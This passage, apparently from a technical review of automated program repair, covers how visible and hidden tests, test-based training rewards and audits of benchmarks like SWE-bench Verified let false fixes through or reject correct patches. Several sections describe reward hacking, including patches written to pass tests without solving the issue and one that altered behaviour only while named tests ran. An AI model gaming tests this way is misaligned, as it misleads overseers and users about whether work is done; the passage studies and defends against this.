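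The formula from the previous section gives a sense of the size of these effects. Take 100 faults where each candidate has a 2 per cent chance of being correct and a 2 per cent chance of being a false fix, and suppose the extra tests catch three quarters of false fixes:

| Use of the extra tests | Candidates per fault | Correct patches | False fixes | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 49 | 49 | 2 |
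| Filter after the search | 100 | 49 | 12 | 39 |
| Part of the search | 100 | 74 | 18 | 8 |
| Part of the search, with slow tests | 10 | 18 | 4 | 78 |

Using the tests during the search gives 25 more correct patches than filtering. It also gives six more false fixes, because the system replaces some of the rejected patches with new false ones. The last row assumes the extra tests are so slow that the system can try only a tenth as many candidates in the same time. In that case, filtering is much better.

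The example also assumes that the extra tests do not change which candidates the system proposes, but for most systems they do. GenProg keeps the variants that pass the most tests, a constraint solver has more conditions to satisfy, and an agent can read the new tests.

Some filters work without expected outputs. Yu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that runs the patched program on generated inputs and rejects the patch if it causes a crash or a memory error. Another tool searches for inputs on which the patch changes the program's behaviour, and a person then supplies the right output.

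Tests used to filter patches cannot also serve as the hidden test set. If the operator keeps only patches that pass them, the overfitting rate measured on those tests is zero by construction.

### Enlarging the suite to 100 and 1,000 tests

The best evidence on the size of the visible suite comes from Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*. They used IntroClass, the collection of student programs that Smith and colleagues and Le and colleagues had used. IntroClass comes with 13 to 18 tests per assignment, to which they added about 100, and then about 1,000.

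For most assignments, the added tests covered every input within a fixed range. For the median of three numbers, the smaller added set had all 125 combinations of whole numbers from −2 to 2, and the larger had all 1,000 combinations from −5 to 4. A reference program supplied the expected outputs.

GenProg, Angelix, Nopol and AutoFix each ran with a limit of two hours per repair. AutoFix repairs programs in the Eiffel language and generates its own tests. The tools work on different programming languages and therefore different versions of the collection, so the results are not a ranking of the tools.

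Zemín and colleagues judged the patches against formal specifications instead of hidden tests. For each assignment, they wrote a specification of what must be true of the output for any valid input. They used Pex, a tool that analyses the paths through a program, to search for inputs that make the patched program violate the specification, and confirmed each violation by running the program on that input. Pex can miss faults, so some patches in the "correct" column may still be wrong.

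| Tool (programs attempted) | Visible tests | Correct patches | False fixes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nopol (297) | Original | 6 | 26 | 0 |
| | About 100 more | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| | About 1,000 more | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Angelix (359) | Original | 23 | 66 | 5 |
| | About 100 more | 33 | 3 | 47 |
| | About 1,000 more | 16 | 4 | 69 |
| GenProg (570) | Original | 30 | 97 | 2 |
| | About 100 more | 10 | 246 | 135 |
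| | About 1,000 more | 11 | 182 | 237 |

AutoFix patched only one program, incorrectly.

The extra tests removed 24 of Nopol's 26 false fixes and added no correct patches, so they had the same effect as a filter. Nopol never ran out of time because it ignores redundant tests.

When Angelix was given about 100 more tests during the search, it found ten more correct patches and nearly all of its false fixes disappeared. With about 1,000 more, it ran out of time more often and found fewer correct patches than it had with the original tests.

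GenProg's false fixes more than doubled with the first enlargement of the test suite, contrary to the study's summary that larger suites reduced overfitting. Zemín and colleagues attribute this to the tool's randomness, but that is hard to believe. With 100 tests added, GenProg patched 67 median programs, and none of the patches was correct, even though those tests include every ordering of three numbers, including ties. A program that only compares its three inputs and returns one of them cannot pass all of these tests and still be wrong. All 15 of Angelix's median patches were correct with the same addition. An error in the scripts that ran GenProg's larger suites, like those Qi and colleagues found in its original evaluation, seems at least as likely as chance.

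Zemín and colleagues also examined Angelix patches published by Le and colleagues. On three assignments, 422 distinct patches passed IntroClass's own tests, but Pex found a violation in 342 of them (81 per cent). Zemín and colleagues treat IntroClass's tests as hidden, but Angelix probably had access to some of them when it generated the patches, so the figure overstates how often false fixes pass tests that really are hidden. It still suggests that fewer than 20 tests are not enough, even for a 20-line program.

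### Tests generated from the faulty program

Zemín and colleagues could add a thousand tests because they had a correct program to supply the expected outputs. An operator facing a new fault has only the faulty program. A test generator can run it on many inputs and record its outputs, but some of them will be wrong.

Yu and colleagues' method, UnsatGuided, tries to keep the useful tests and discard the harmful ones:

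1. Nopol finds a patch using the handwritten tests.
2. The test generator EvoSuite writes tests for the files that this patch changes.
3. UnsatGuided adds one generated test to the visible suite and runs Nopol again, allowing twice as long as the original search took.
4. If Nopol finds a patch, the test stays and the new patch replaces the old one. If not, UnsatGuided drops the test.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for every generated test.

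Step 4 catches a harmful test only if it contradicts the handwritten tests, and many harmful tests do not. Nopol could patch 42 of the 224 faults, and for 17 of these EvoSuite wrote at least one test with a wrong expected output. UnsatGuided removed all the wrong tests for only four of the 17, where removal was least needed because Nopol's original patch already handled the inputs correctly. For the other 13, the original patch was an incomplete fix, and UnsatGuided removed none of the wrong tests for 11 faults and only some for two.

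Regressions became less severe for 16 faults and more severe for two. Incomplete fixes improved for two faults and got worse for two.

In a mathematics library, a block of code that should run only when the product of two values is above zero also ran when the product was zero. The repair tool Nopol first produced a false fix that stopped the block from ever running. With the generated tests, which recorded what the block did for positive products, Nopol produced a correct patch that excluded only zero products in 21 of 30 repeats.

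The method is slow because it repeats the search for every generated test. Most repairs took an hour or less, but one went from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

A language model can write tests from the issue text instead, which avoids copying the faulty program's behaviour, but its tests are often wrong for other reasons. *ExecCritic* (2026) measured how often a model's test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix, using issues from SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.5-35B wrote such a test for 22.2 per cent of the issues, and for 62.2 per cent after training for this task. An operator repairing a new fault has no reference fix, so cannot tell which tests are sound.

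### Tests as a training reward

Developers of coding models also use tests as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that passed. A weak test used in training can therefore affect every patch the model writes afterwards, whereas in an ordinary search it can let through one false fix.

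The usual reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give credit for partial progress, but it would also give the unrepaired leap-year function a reward of 0.75, because it already passes three of its four tests. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeLift* that a suite may check one feature with a single hard test and another with a hundred trivial ones. Their method groups tests that reject the same patches, so near-duplicates do not count many times. It also groups patches that pass the same tests, then gives more weight to test groups that few patch groups pass.

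#### Strengthening 4,909 loose suites

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether better tests produce a better model. They collected 21,099 repair tasks from three public training sets and kept the 17,861 whose tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix.

An agent running Qwen3.8-27B then probed each suite by writing wrong patches that someone might plausibly produce from the issue text and running them through the training scorer. On 5,351 tasks (30 per cent), such a patch earned the full reward. For example, one issue in Pillow, an image library, reported that inverting a black-and-white image caused an error. The only test that decided the reward called the inversion function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

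The agent also wrote correct patches that differed from the reference fix. On another 3,143 tasks (18 per cent), the tests were too strict. For example, one test required a function to return its help text, although printing it would have resolved the issue.

Liu and colleagues tried to strengthen the 5,351 loose suites. They gave an agent the issue, the reference fix and copies of the tests to edit. Every new check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour, so that the tests would not just require the reference fix's code. The new suite had to pass on the reference fix and fail on the faulty program. The agent produced an acceptable suite for 4,909 tasks (92 per cent) and judged that another 281 suites were not loose. It typically added about 30 lines of test code.

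One of these tasks was to make doccmd, a program that runs commands on the code examples in documentation, accept whole directories. A wrong patch looked only for files ending in ".md" or ".rst", ignoring the user's settings, and passed the original tests. The new tests set a different file ending and checked that doccmd processed files with that ending.

Liu and colleagues then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with the strengthened ones. They evaluated both on 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts per task.

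| | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | At most 55.5% in the first 350 steps | 59.1% at step 200 |
| Training tasks solved in all eight attempts, by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

The copy with strengthened tests outperformed the other at every point where Liu and colleagues compared them, even though it appeared to learn less from its training tasks. Some of the other copy's apparent successes were probably false fixes.

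A low training score does not by itself show that the tests are good, so finding out which set of tests trains the better model requires a separate evaluation. In another comparison, Liu and colleagues trained one model on 7,500 tasks that had passed all their checks and another on 7,500 that had mostly failed them. This time the model trained on the better tasks did better on SWE-bench Verified and solved more of its training tasks (35.3 per cent against 23.8).

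Most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use one training run per arm. In similar experiments, Liu and colleagues treated differences below about 2 points as noise, and the gap here is larger. *Arctic-SWE* does not identify which shortcuts the model learned from the original tests.

#### A case where weak tests did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found almost no effect in a similar experiment that was preregistered. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python functions, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set of about 105 per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

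The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The analysis ruled out a gap above 0.75 points at the 95 per cent level. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, but the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and they did not become more common during training.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks with loose tests, while many of Zhang's tasks had adequate ones. Liu's agent also worked through whole projects, which offer more opportunities for shortcuts than short functions do. Zhang does not extend the finding to larger models or longer training.

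Zhang's method for finding weak test suites takes little compute but requires a stronger suite for comparison. Before training, the model writes 16 solutions to each task, and the operator counts those that pass the weak tests but fail the strong ones. This count predicted well on which tasks wrong programs would earn rewards during training (rank correlation of 0.80).

### An audit of training environments

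A patch written to cheat may be correct by accident, so a test suite that accepts it is not necessarily weak. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran the patches to check for this.

Rajan asked a language model to attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, the model saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, then wrote at most three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches and compared those that passed with the reference fix, first as text and then by behaviour. For the behaviour comparison, another model wrote a script that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counted as a hack only if its results differed from the reference fix's on at least one input.

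| Attacking model | Tasks with a hack | Tasks with a hack that differs on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% (11 of 49) | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A published rate of hackable tasks therefore means little without the name of the attacking model. The right-hand column is safer to quote, because a patch can differ from the reference fix on unusual inputs and still be acceptable. The tasks come from only two projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy.

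Without the comparison with the reference fix, Claude Sonnet 4's total would have been 14 tasks instead of 11. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference fix, 31 per cent of its passing "hacks" were the reference fix. Other hacks were blatant, such as a patch for Astropy that changed the program's behaviour only when one of two named test functions was running.

Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of these, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed the differing patches and judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong and most of the other differences to be harmless. No person checked the verdicts.

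#### Tests that did not repair the suite

The first version of the audit, in June 2026, reported that new tests had repaired 9 of 11 weak tasks. That count relied on a language model's predictions of whether each test would block the hacks. Rajan ran the tests for a later version. Three of the 11 tasks had no real hack, and in one run covering the other eight, the model labeled seven as repaired when only one was.

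Many of the new tests would have rejected correct patches. In another run, 65 of 105 (61.9 per cent) failed on the reference fix. Discarding such tests still left some that did not block the hack. Across three runs that discarded them, 16 of the 42 tests that the model had endorsed and that Rajan could check passed on both the reference fix and the hack.

By November, Rajan was counting a repair only if a new test passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong patch. By this standard, the audit has produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches it has identified in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data.

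Liu and colleagues used a weaker standard for their 4,909 suites. Each suite had to fail on the faulty program, but it did not have to fail on the wrong patch that had exposed its weakness. Some of the strengthened suites may therefore still accept that patch, in which case the experiment could understate the benefit of good tests. They later required suites to fail on the wrong patch too, and have tried this on 20 tasks. Anyone who adds a test because of a known false fix should check that it fails on both the faulty program and the false fix, and passes on the reference fix.

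### Which tests to show and which to keep back

A workable approach is to show the system enough tests to make each requirement clear, and to hold back tests of the same requirements with other inputs or in new combinations. For the leap-year function, visible tests on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 cover every part of the leap-year rule, and the operator can hold back 2100, 2400 and a few ordinary years. A random split could put both 2000 and 2400 in the hidden set, leaving the system with no example of a century year that is a leap year.

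Some tests need separate treatment:

| Kind of test | Where to use it |
|---|---|
| Demands something that the task description does not mention | Show it, or add the requirement to the description. If hidden, it would reject correct patches. |
| Records what the faulty program does now | Show it if it also passes on the reference fix. Without a reference fix, run it after the search and have a person look at any failure. |
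| Correct but slow | Run it on finished patches, as a filter separate from the hidden tests. |
| Written by a language model from the issue | Have a person check the expected output before showing it. |
| Written to expose a false fix that the system has already produced | Show it in later searches, and write a new hidden test for the same requirement. |

Liu and colleagues found the problem in the first row often enough to rewrite the issue text for 1,233 tasks.

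Holding back a test means holding back its result too, as Ahmed and colleagues' refinement loop showed. Once a test has been visible to the system, it can't be used as a hidden test for the same fault.

If the tests will serve as a training reward, the operator should hold out whole tasks, and preferably whole projects, because a model can learn a project's code from one task and use it in another. Liu and colleagues checked for overlap and found one project, Flask, in both their main training set, where it supplied a single task, and SWE-bench Verified.

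The right number of visible tests depends on the repair system, as the results for Nopol and Angelix show. The operator can find it by repeating the trial runs from the previous section with suites of several sizes and the same time limit. If a larger suite reduces false fixes without reducing correct patches, it is worth using. If it leads to more timeouts and fewer correct patches, as 1,000 extra tests did for Angelix, the operator should move some of the tests to the filter.

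## Writing hidden tests and checking that they are fair

Hidden tests can pass false fixes and reject correct patches. Making a test stricter usually reduces the first error but increases the second, so an operator needs to measure both before relying on a hidden suite.

### Five sources of hidden tests

An operator who already has a test suite can split it at random and hide one part. This takes little work and exposes patches that special-case the visible inputs, but neither part tests behaviour that the original suite missed. A random split can also leave one part with no test of a requirement. If two of ten tests check a requirement, an even split puts both in the same half 44 per cent of the time. Grouping the tests by requirement and splitting each group avoids this.

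A second suite, written from the task description by someone who has not seen the first, can expose a misreading that the first suite missed. Writing a second suite takes more work, and its author may interpret an ambiguous description differently. If one language model writes both the patch and the hidden tests, both may contain the same misreading, so Wu and colleagues ask evaluators to record any models and prompts used for both.

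Hidden tests can also combine features that the task already specifies, as SpecBench's do, to catch parts that do not work together. However, a task may describe two features without defining how they should interact. For example, the description of a calendar program might cover weekly meetings and public holidays, but not whether a meeting takes place on a holiday.

If a reference fix exists, a test generator can run the program with that fix applied on thousands of inputs and record the outputs as the expected ones. These outputs are only as correct as the fix, and some will reflect arbitrary choices in it.

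Finally, the operator can use the tests that the project's developers wrote with their fix or afterwards, as SWE-bench does. These developers know the program well, but they usually wrote the tests to check one particular fix.

| Source | Good at catching | Tends to miss | How it can reject a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of one suite | Special-casing of the visible inputs | Whatever the suite's authors overlooked | The original suite already had an unfair test |
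| Independently written suite | Misread requirements | Cases that neither author considered | Its author resolves an ambiguity differently |
| Combinations of specified features | Parts that do not work together | Unusual inputs to a single feature | The task does not settle how the features interact |
| Generated from the reference fix | Regressions and incomplete fixes | Faults in the reference fix, and inputs that the generator cannot build | The reference fix makes an arbitrary choice, or the input is not allowed |
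| Developers' later tests | The reported fault | Mistakes that the developers' own fix did not make | The tests use names or features that the task does not mention |

### The no-new-requirement rule

A hidden test may use new inputs, but it may not add requirements to the task. Requirements can come from the task description, the program's documentation, or existing behaviour that the task gives no reason to change, but not from the code of the reference fix. *TestJack* (2026) instructs auditors to settle any dispute by the specification and to treat the reference fix only as a convenience. A test may therefore check the exact wording of an error message if the task states that wording, but not if it appears only in the reference fix.

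OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two ways of breaking this rule. "Narrow" tests require a particular implementation. One task asks for Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, to include type hints in its diagrams. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. A patch that shows the type hints correctly but has no function of that name fails before the tests start.

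"Wide" tests check features that the task description leaves out. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in one function. The benchmark's task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested repair but failed the tests for the other two problems.

Unfair tests can also reward memorisation. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. The task was one of 31 that the model solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. A model that has seen the project's later history has an advantage on such tests over a better programmer who has not.

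To enforce the rule, the operator can give a developer the task description, the original program and the hidden test, but not the reference fix. The developer has to identify the sentence in the description or the behaviour of the original program that requires the expected result. If there is none, the operator should delete the test or add the missing requirement to the description before the search starts. Wu and colleagues ask evaluators to report such additions, because they change the task.

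### How often hidden tests reject correct patches

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks: narrow tests in 35.5 per cent, wide tests in 18.8 per cent, and other problems in 5.1 per cent. OpenAI's summary describes all 59.4 per cent as having tests that reject correct patches, but its breakdown supports this only for the narrow and wide tests, which affected 54.3 per cent of the tasks.

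The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 audited tasks, not to all 500, as *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also warns. OpenAI chose the 138 because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests make a task harder to pass, so a sample of hard tasks will contain a larger share of them. Since 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 tasks, at least 16 per cent of the benchmark is affected. Some of the other 362 tasks may also have unfair tests that o3's patches happened to satisfy. The audit is also a poor guide to tests that are too weak, because those make a task easier and keep it out of the sample.

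OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each one. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the other review. Agents used to audit a hidden suite are therefore likely to miss some weak tests.

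Another group has published a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), it revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. These tests enforced details such as exact strings, data types or the order of results.

Tests written around one implementation can reject correct patches and accept faulty ones. *AuraForge* (2026) analysed 179 wrong verdicts from security tests, which check whether a patch closes a security hole. The human-written tests accounted for 106 false rejections and 30 false acceptances. Some tests rejected any repair that differed from the developers' own. Others checked only one input or replaced part of the program with a stand-in, so they passed patches that left the hole open.

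### How often hidden tests accept wrong patches

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they made their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's test files on 877 plausible patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They found that 68 patches (7.8 per cent) failed a test that the reference fix passed, not counting tests of coding style. In one Django task, the patch encoded session data in a way that appears to be incompatible with Django's existing decoder. A decoder test in a file that the benchmark does not run exposed the problem.

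Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, a tool that asks a language model to write tests on which a patch and the reference fix give different results. The model sees both patches, together with examples of how existing tests reach the changed code. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 per cent), most of which had passed all the developers' tests:

| | Same behaviour as the reference fix in PatchDiff's tests | Different behaviour |
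|---|---|---|
| Passed all the developers' tests | 594 | 215 |
| Failed at least one developers' test | 23 | 45 |

A different result does not prove that a patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Half of the incorrect patches had passed all of the developers' tests. Of the 22, eleven broke existing behaviour, six fixed only part of the problem, three made unrelated harmful changes, and two contained plain programming errors.

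One of the incorrect patches was for a bug in SymPy. When automatic evaluation was off, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The patch skipped the check in that mode, so SymPy accepted ordinary points but also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject. PatchDiff exposed this by creating such a point.

Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference fix only because that fix included changes unrelated to the issue. PatchDiff had tested the other two with inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour.

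PatchDiff's safeguard against flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, can let them through. It runs each test 20 times on each version and keeps the test if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once. A test that fails at random in 5 per cent of runs on both versions has a 46 per cent chance of being kept, even though the versions behave identically. Requiring the other version to fail all 20 times would remove nearly all such tests, though it would also remove a few that expose real but intermittent faults.

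#### Faults in reading the results

Some false fixes pass because the evaluator misreads the test results. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found both missing tests and errors of this kind in SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench uses a script that searches the printed log for certain patterns to determine which tests passed. Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description on the next. The script took the description as the name, so one task's list of required tests included a test called "Regression for #9362". Yu, Zhu and colleagues fixed the script, which changed the lists for 271 of the 500 tasks. With the corrected lists, 79 patches that had counted as successes failed.

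They also used GPT-4o to write additional tests, and two of them reviewed every case where a patch and the reference fix gave different results. They found 26 tasks with missing tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed these tasks, 92 (15.7 per cent) failed the new tests. They found the same problem in a SWE-bench task outside Verified, where a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a charting library, had to handle missing data in two lists, *x* and *y*. The original test had gaps in both lists, but when the new test had a gap only in *x*, one agent's patch gave an error.

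The 26 tasks are a minimum, because the method can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed.

### Random testing against a reference fix

PatchDiff writes new tests for each patch. Random testing produces one suite that the operator can reuse for every patch, which also makes it easier to compare repair systems. Ye and colleagues, whose large study of Java patches appeared earlier, used this procedure:

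1. Run a test generator on the program with the reference fix. It tries many inputs and records each result as the expected one, including any exception (an error that interrupts the program).
2. Run the new tests three times on the same program and discard any test that fails.
3. Run the remaining tests on each patch, and treat any failure as evidence of a false fix.

They ran two generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, 30 times each on 117 faults. Step 2 removed just over 2 per cent of the tests. EvoSuite's tests detected 248 of the 381 labelled false fixes, and Randoop's detected 118. Together they detected 274, only 26 more than EvoSuite's alone.

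Test suites that detected a false fix covered 84 per cent of the branches in the faulty class on average, compared with 51 per cent for those that did not. The method did worst on Closure, a JavaScript compiler, where it detected only 9 of 37 false fixes. The generators could not build the complicated inputs a compiler needs, and they could not directly access many of Closure's functions. A generated suite with low coverage is therefore likely to miss many false fixes.

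Recording exceptions as well as output values also helped. DiffTGen, an older tool that compares only values, detected 143 of the same 381 false fixes. Wu and colleagues point out that the two methods differed in other ways, including the time allowed for generating tests, so exceptions may not explain the whole difference.

#### Mistaken labels and false alarms

Ye and colleagues also ran the tests on 257 patches that people had labelled correct, and sixteen failed. Ten of these were the mislabelled false fixes mentioned earlier, and the researchers who had labelled them accepted the correction. In two of the ten, the patch inserted the right statement one or two lines too early, and the program ran out of memory on some inputs. A reviewer would probably not notice this by reading the code.

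The other six failures were false alarms:

- One test set a numerical tolerance to a negative number, which makes no sense for that program.
- Two patches raised the right exception, but from a different function than the reference fix did.
- One patch returned 15.104412573075518 where the reference fix returned 15.104412573075516. The reference fix looked up a stored value, while the patch calculated it.
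- Two involved flaws in the reference fix. One of these patches reported an invalid value that the reference fix silently ignored, so it was arguably the better repair.

Ye and colleagues give the false alarm rate as 6 of 257, or 2.3 per cent. But 160 of the 257 patches had the same code as the reference fix, so they could not fail a stable test made from it. Without these and the ten mislabelled patches, the rate is 6 of 87, or 6.9 per cent. This second rate is more useful to an operator who wants to know how often a generated suite wrongly rejects correct patches that differ from the reference fix.

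Illegal inputs can cause far more false alarms than this. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used agents to look for faults in programs that had passed the official tests of AtCoder, a programming contest site. The audit found at least 906 faulty programs, after excluding 1,094 others that failed only on inputs the contest rules forbid. It also removed 24 false alarms caused by rounding. A test generator therefore needs to check that its inputs are allowed, and numerical tests need a stated tolerance.

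### Stronger tests that fit only the reference fix

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified while trying to avoid false rejections. In the first stage, GPT-5 wrote new tests from the issue, the reference fix and the developers' tests. It then loosened any test that seemed too specific to the reference fix, and added tests for related lines of code that no test had run.

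In the second stage, GPT-5 wrote variants of the reference fix that passed the original tests. Three language models voted on whether each variant was equivalent to the reference fix. If a wrong variant passed the strengthened tests, GPT-5 wrote a test to reject it. If an equivalent variant failed, GPT-5 loosened the test that rejected it.

The 30 leading agents submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, but 2,184 of these (19.8 per cent) failed the final tests. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

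Despite the two rounds of loosening, 53 of the 500 tasks still had new tests tied to the reference fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues found them by inspecting every task, and revised or removed the tests before calculating the final results. Excluding those 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches. The other 501 rejections, 23 per cent of the total, therefore depend on how well the researchers corrected the tests by hand.

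Wu and colleagues note that the reported false-negative rate of 10.6 per cent (53 of 500) is the share of tasks with an unfair new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Measuring the second share would require running the tests on patches already known to be correct.

One of their examples, from Astropy, shows how hard it is to write a fair test from a reference fix. A new test required the exact text of an error message. The loosened version looks for the words "expected", "found" and "first column", and for the names of the two columns. A patch that gave the same information but wrote "missing" instead of "expected" would still fail.

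In the other example, a Django task asks for the database password to be passed through an environment variable, and environment variables must be text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. Yu, Cao and colleagues added a test with a number as the password, and 25 patches failed it. They count all 25 as wrong, but their summary of the issue does not mention passwords that are numbers. The test is fair only if Django's documentation or earlier behaviour allowed such passwords.

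### Testing the hidden suite before use

A hidden suite is itself a program that can contain faults, so the operator should try it on patches whose correctness is already known. After checking every test against the no-new-requirement rule, the operator runs the suite on four kinds of program:

1. **The unrepaired program.** Tests of the fault should fail and tests of existing behaviour should pass. The operator keeps these results as the baseline for judging patches.
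2. **The reference fix.** Every test should pass, every time. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had to drop two of 542 short programming tasks because the reference solutions failed their own hidden tests. About 20 repeats are better than three. A test that fails at random in 5 per cent of runs has an 86 per cent chance of surviving three runs and a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20. The operator should also check that the evaluator reports one result for each test.
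3. **Several deliberately false fixes.** Each must pass the visible tests and break a stated requirement. They should include a deletion of the failing feature, a special case for the visible inputs, a repair of only one case, and a repair that breaks something nearby. False fixes from earlier trial runs are also useful.
4. **Several valid alternatives.** These are correct patches that differ from the reference fix in more than wording. A good way to get them is to ask developers to solve the task from its description alone.

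The operator then calculates two rates:

catch rate = false fixes that fail at least one hidden test ÷ all false fixes tried

false rejection rate = valid alternatives that fail at least one hidden test ÷ all valid alternatives tried

For the earlier leap-year function, the hidden tests use 2028, 2100, 2400 and the year 0. The expected answers come from running the reference fix. All the patches below pass the visible tests on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024.

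| Program | 2028 | 2100 | 2400 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | true | false | true | true |
| Unrepaired program | true | **true** | true | true |
| *False fixes* | | | | |
| Divisible by 4 and not equal to 1900 | true | **true** | true | true |
| True only for 2000 and 2024 | **false** | false | **false** | **false** |
| Divisible by 4 and not by 100, or equal to 2000 | true | false | **false** | **false** |
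| Divisible by 4, and either not by 100 or also by 200 | true | false | true | true |
| *Valid alternatives* | | | | |
| Correct rule, as a series of separate conditions | true | false | true | true |
| Correct rule, from a date library | true | false | true | true |
| Correct rule, with an error for the year 0 | true | false | true | **error** |

*Differences from the expected answer in bold.*

The suite catches three of the four false fixes (75 per cent) and rejects one of the three valid alternatives (33 per cent). The false fix that the suite misses uses 200 where the rule needs 400, and a test on the year 2200 would expose it. The false rejection comes from the test on the year 0. The calendar goes straight from 1 BC to AD 1, so there is no year 0, and the task does not define what the function should do with it. The operator should add the test on 2200 and remove the one on 0.

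The revised suite rejects all four false fixes and accepts all three alternatives, but these results are not a fair estimate of its quality because the operator changed the suite to fit these patches. Measuring its error rates again requires new patches, just as measuring a repair system requires new tests.

The number of false fixes also matters. If a suite catches 10 out of 10 new false fixes, its true catch rate could still be as low as 74 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). The suite would have to catch about 60 out of 60 to show that the rate is above 95 per cent. Most operators can't write that many false fixes for one task, but they can pool the results from many tasks and report the rates for the whole benchmark. They can later use the pooled rates to help correct the system's score.

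The catch rate also depends on which false fixes the operator tries. Rajan found that a stronger model could break many more test suites than a weaker one, so false fixes from an old model may inflate the rate. Ten versions of the same mistake are also less informative than ten different mistakes. Variety matters for the valid alternatives too. One variant in SWE-ABS that counted as equivalent differed from the reference fix only in a missing comment, so it could not reveal an unfair test.

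Running the suite on only the unrepaired program and the reference fix is not enough. SWEPatchTest, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, evaluates generated test suites on 619 tasks with large pools of patches. The best suites failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix in 59.29 per cent of tasks. They also judged every sampled patch correctly in only 9.21 per cent of tasks. The second figure is low partly because a single wrong verdict counts as failure, and because the patch labels come from the benchmarks' own tests, which contain errors.

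A test suite can achieve a low false acceptance rate by rejecting nearly every patch, so neither this rate nor the false rejection rate is useful alone. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, filtering patches with generated tests raised the share of accepted patches that were correct to 47.8 per cent, but it also rejected four fifths of the correct patches.

### Deciding disputed cases

Some patches will fail a hidden test and still look reasonable. The operator should settle in advance how to handle them, preferably with reviewers who do not know which system wrote the patch. For each disputed failure, the reviewers can take these steps:

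1. Check that the test's input is allowed. If not, the test is invalid.
2. Look for the expected result in the task description, then in the documentation and existing behaviour. They should do this before reading the reference fix, so that its choices do not come to seem like the only natural ones.
3. If the result follows from one of these sources, the patch is wrong. If the patch's behaviour also satisfies them, the test is unfair.
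4. If the sources do not settle the matter, record the patch as undecided.

The 51 uncertain cases in the PatchDiff study show how common step 4 can be. In one of them, the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file. The agent's patch left out the canvas (the object a figure is drawn on) when saving, so the canvas was missing when the figure was reloaded. The reference fix kept it available. The issue requires only that the error go away, so either behaviour might be acceptable.

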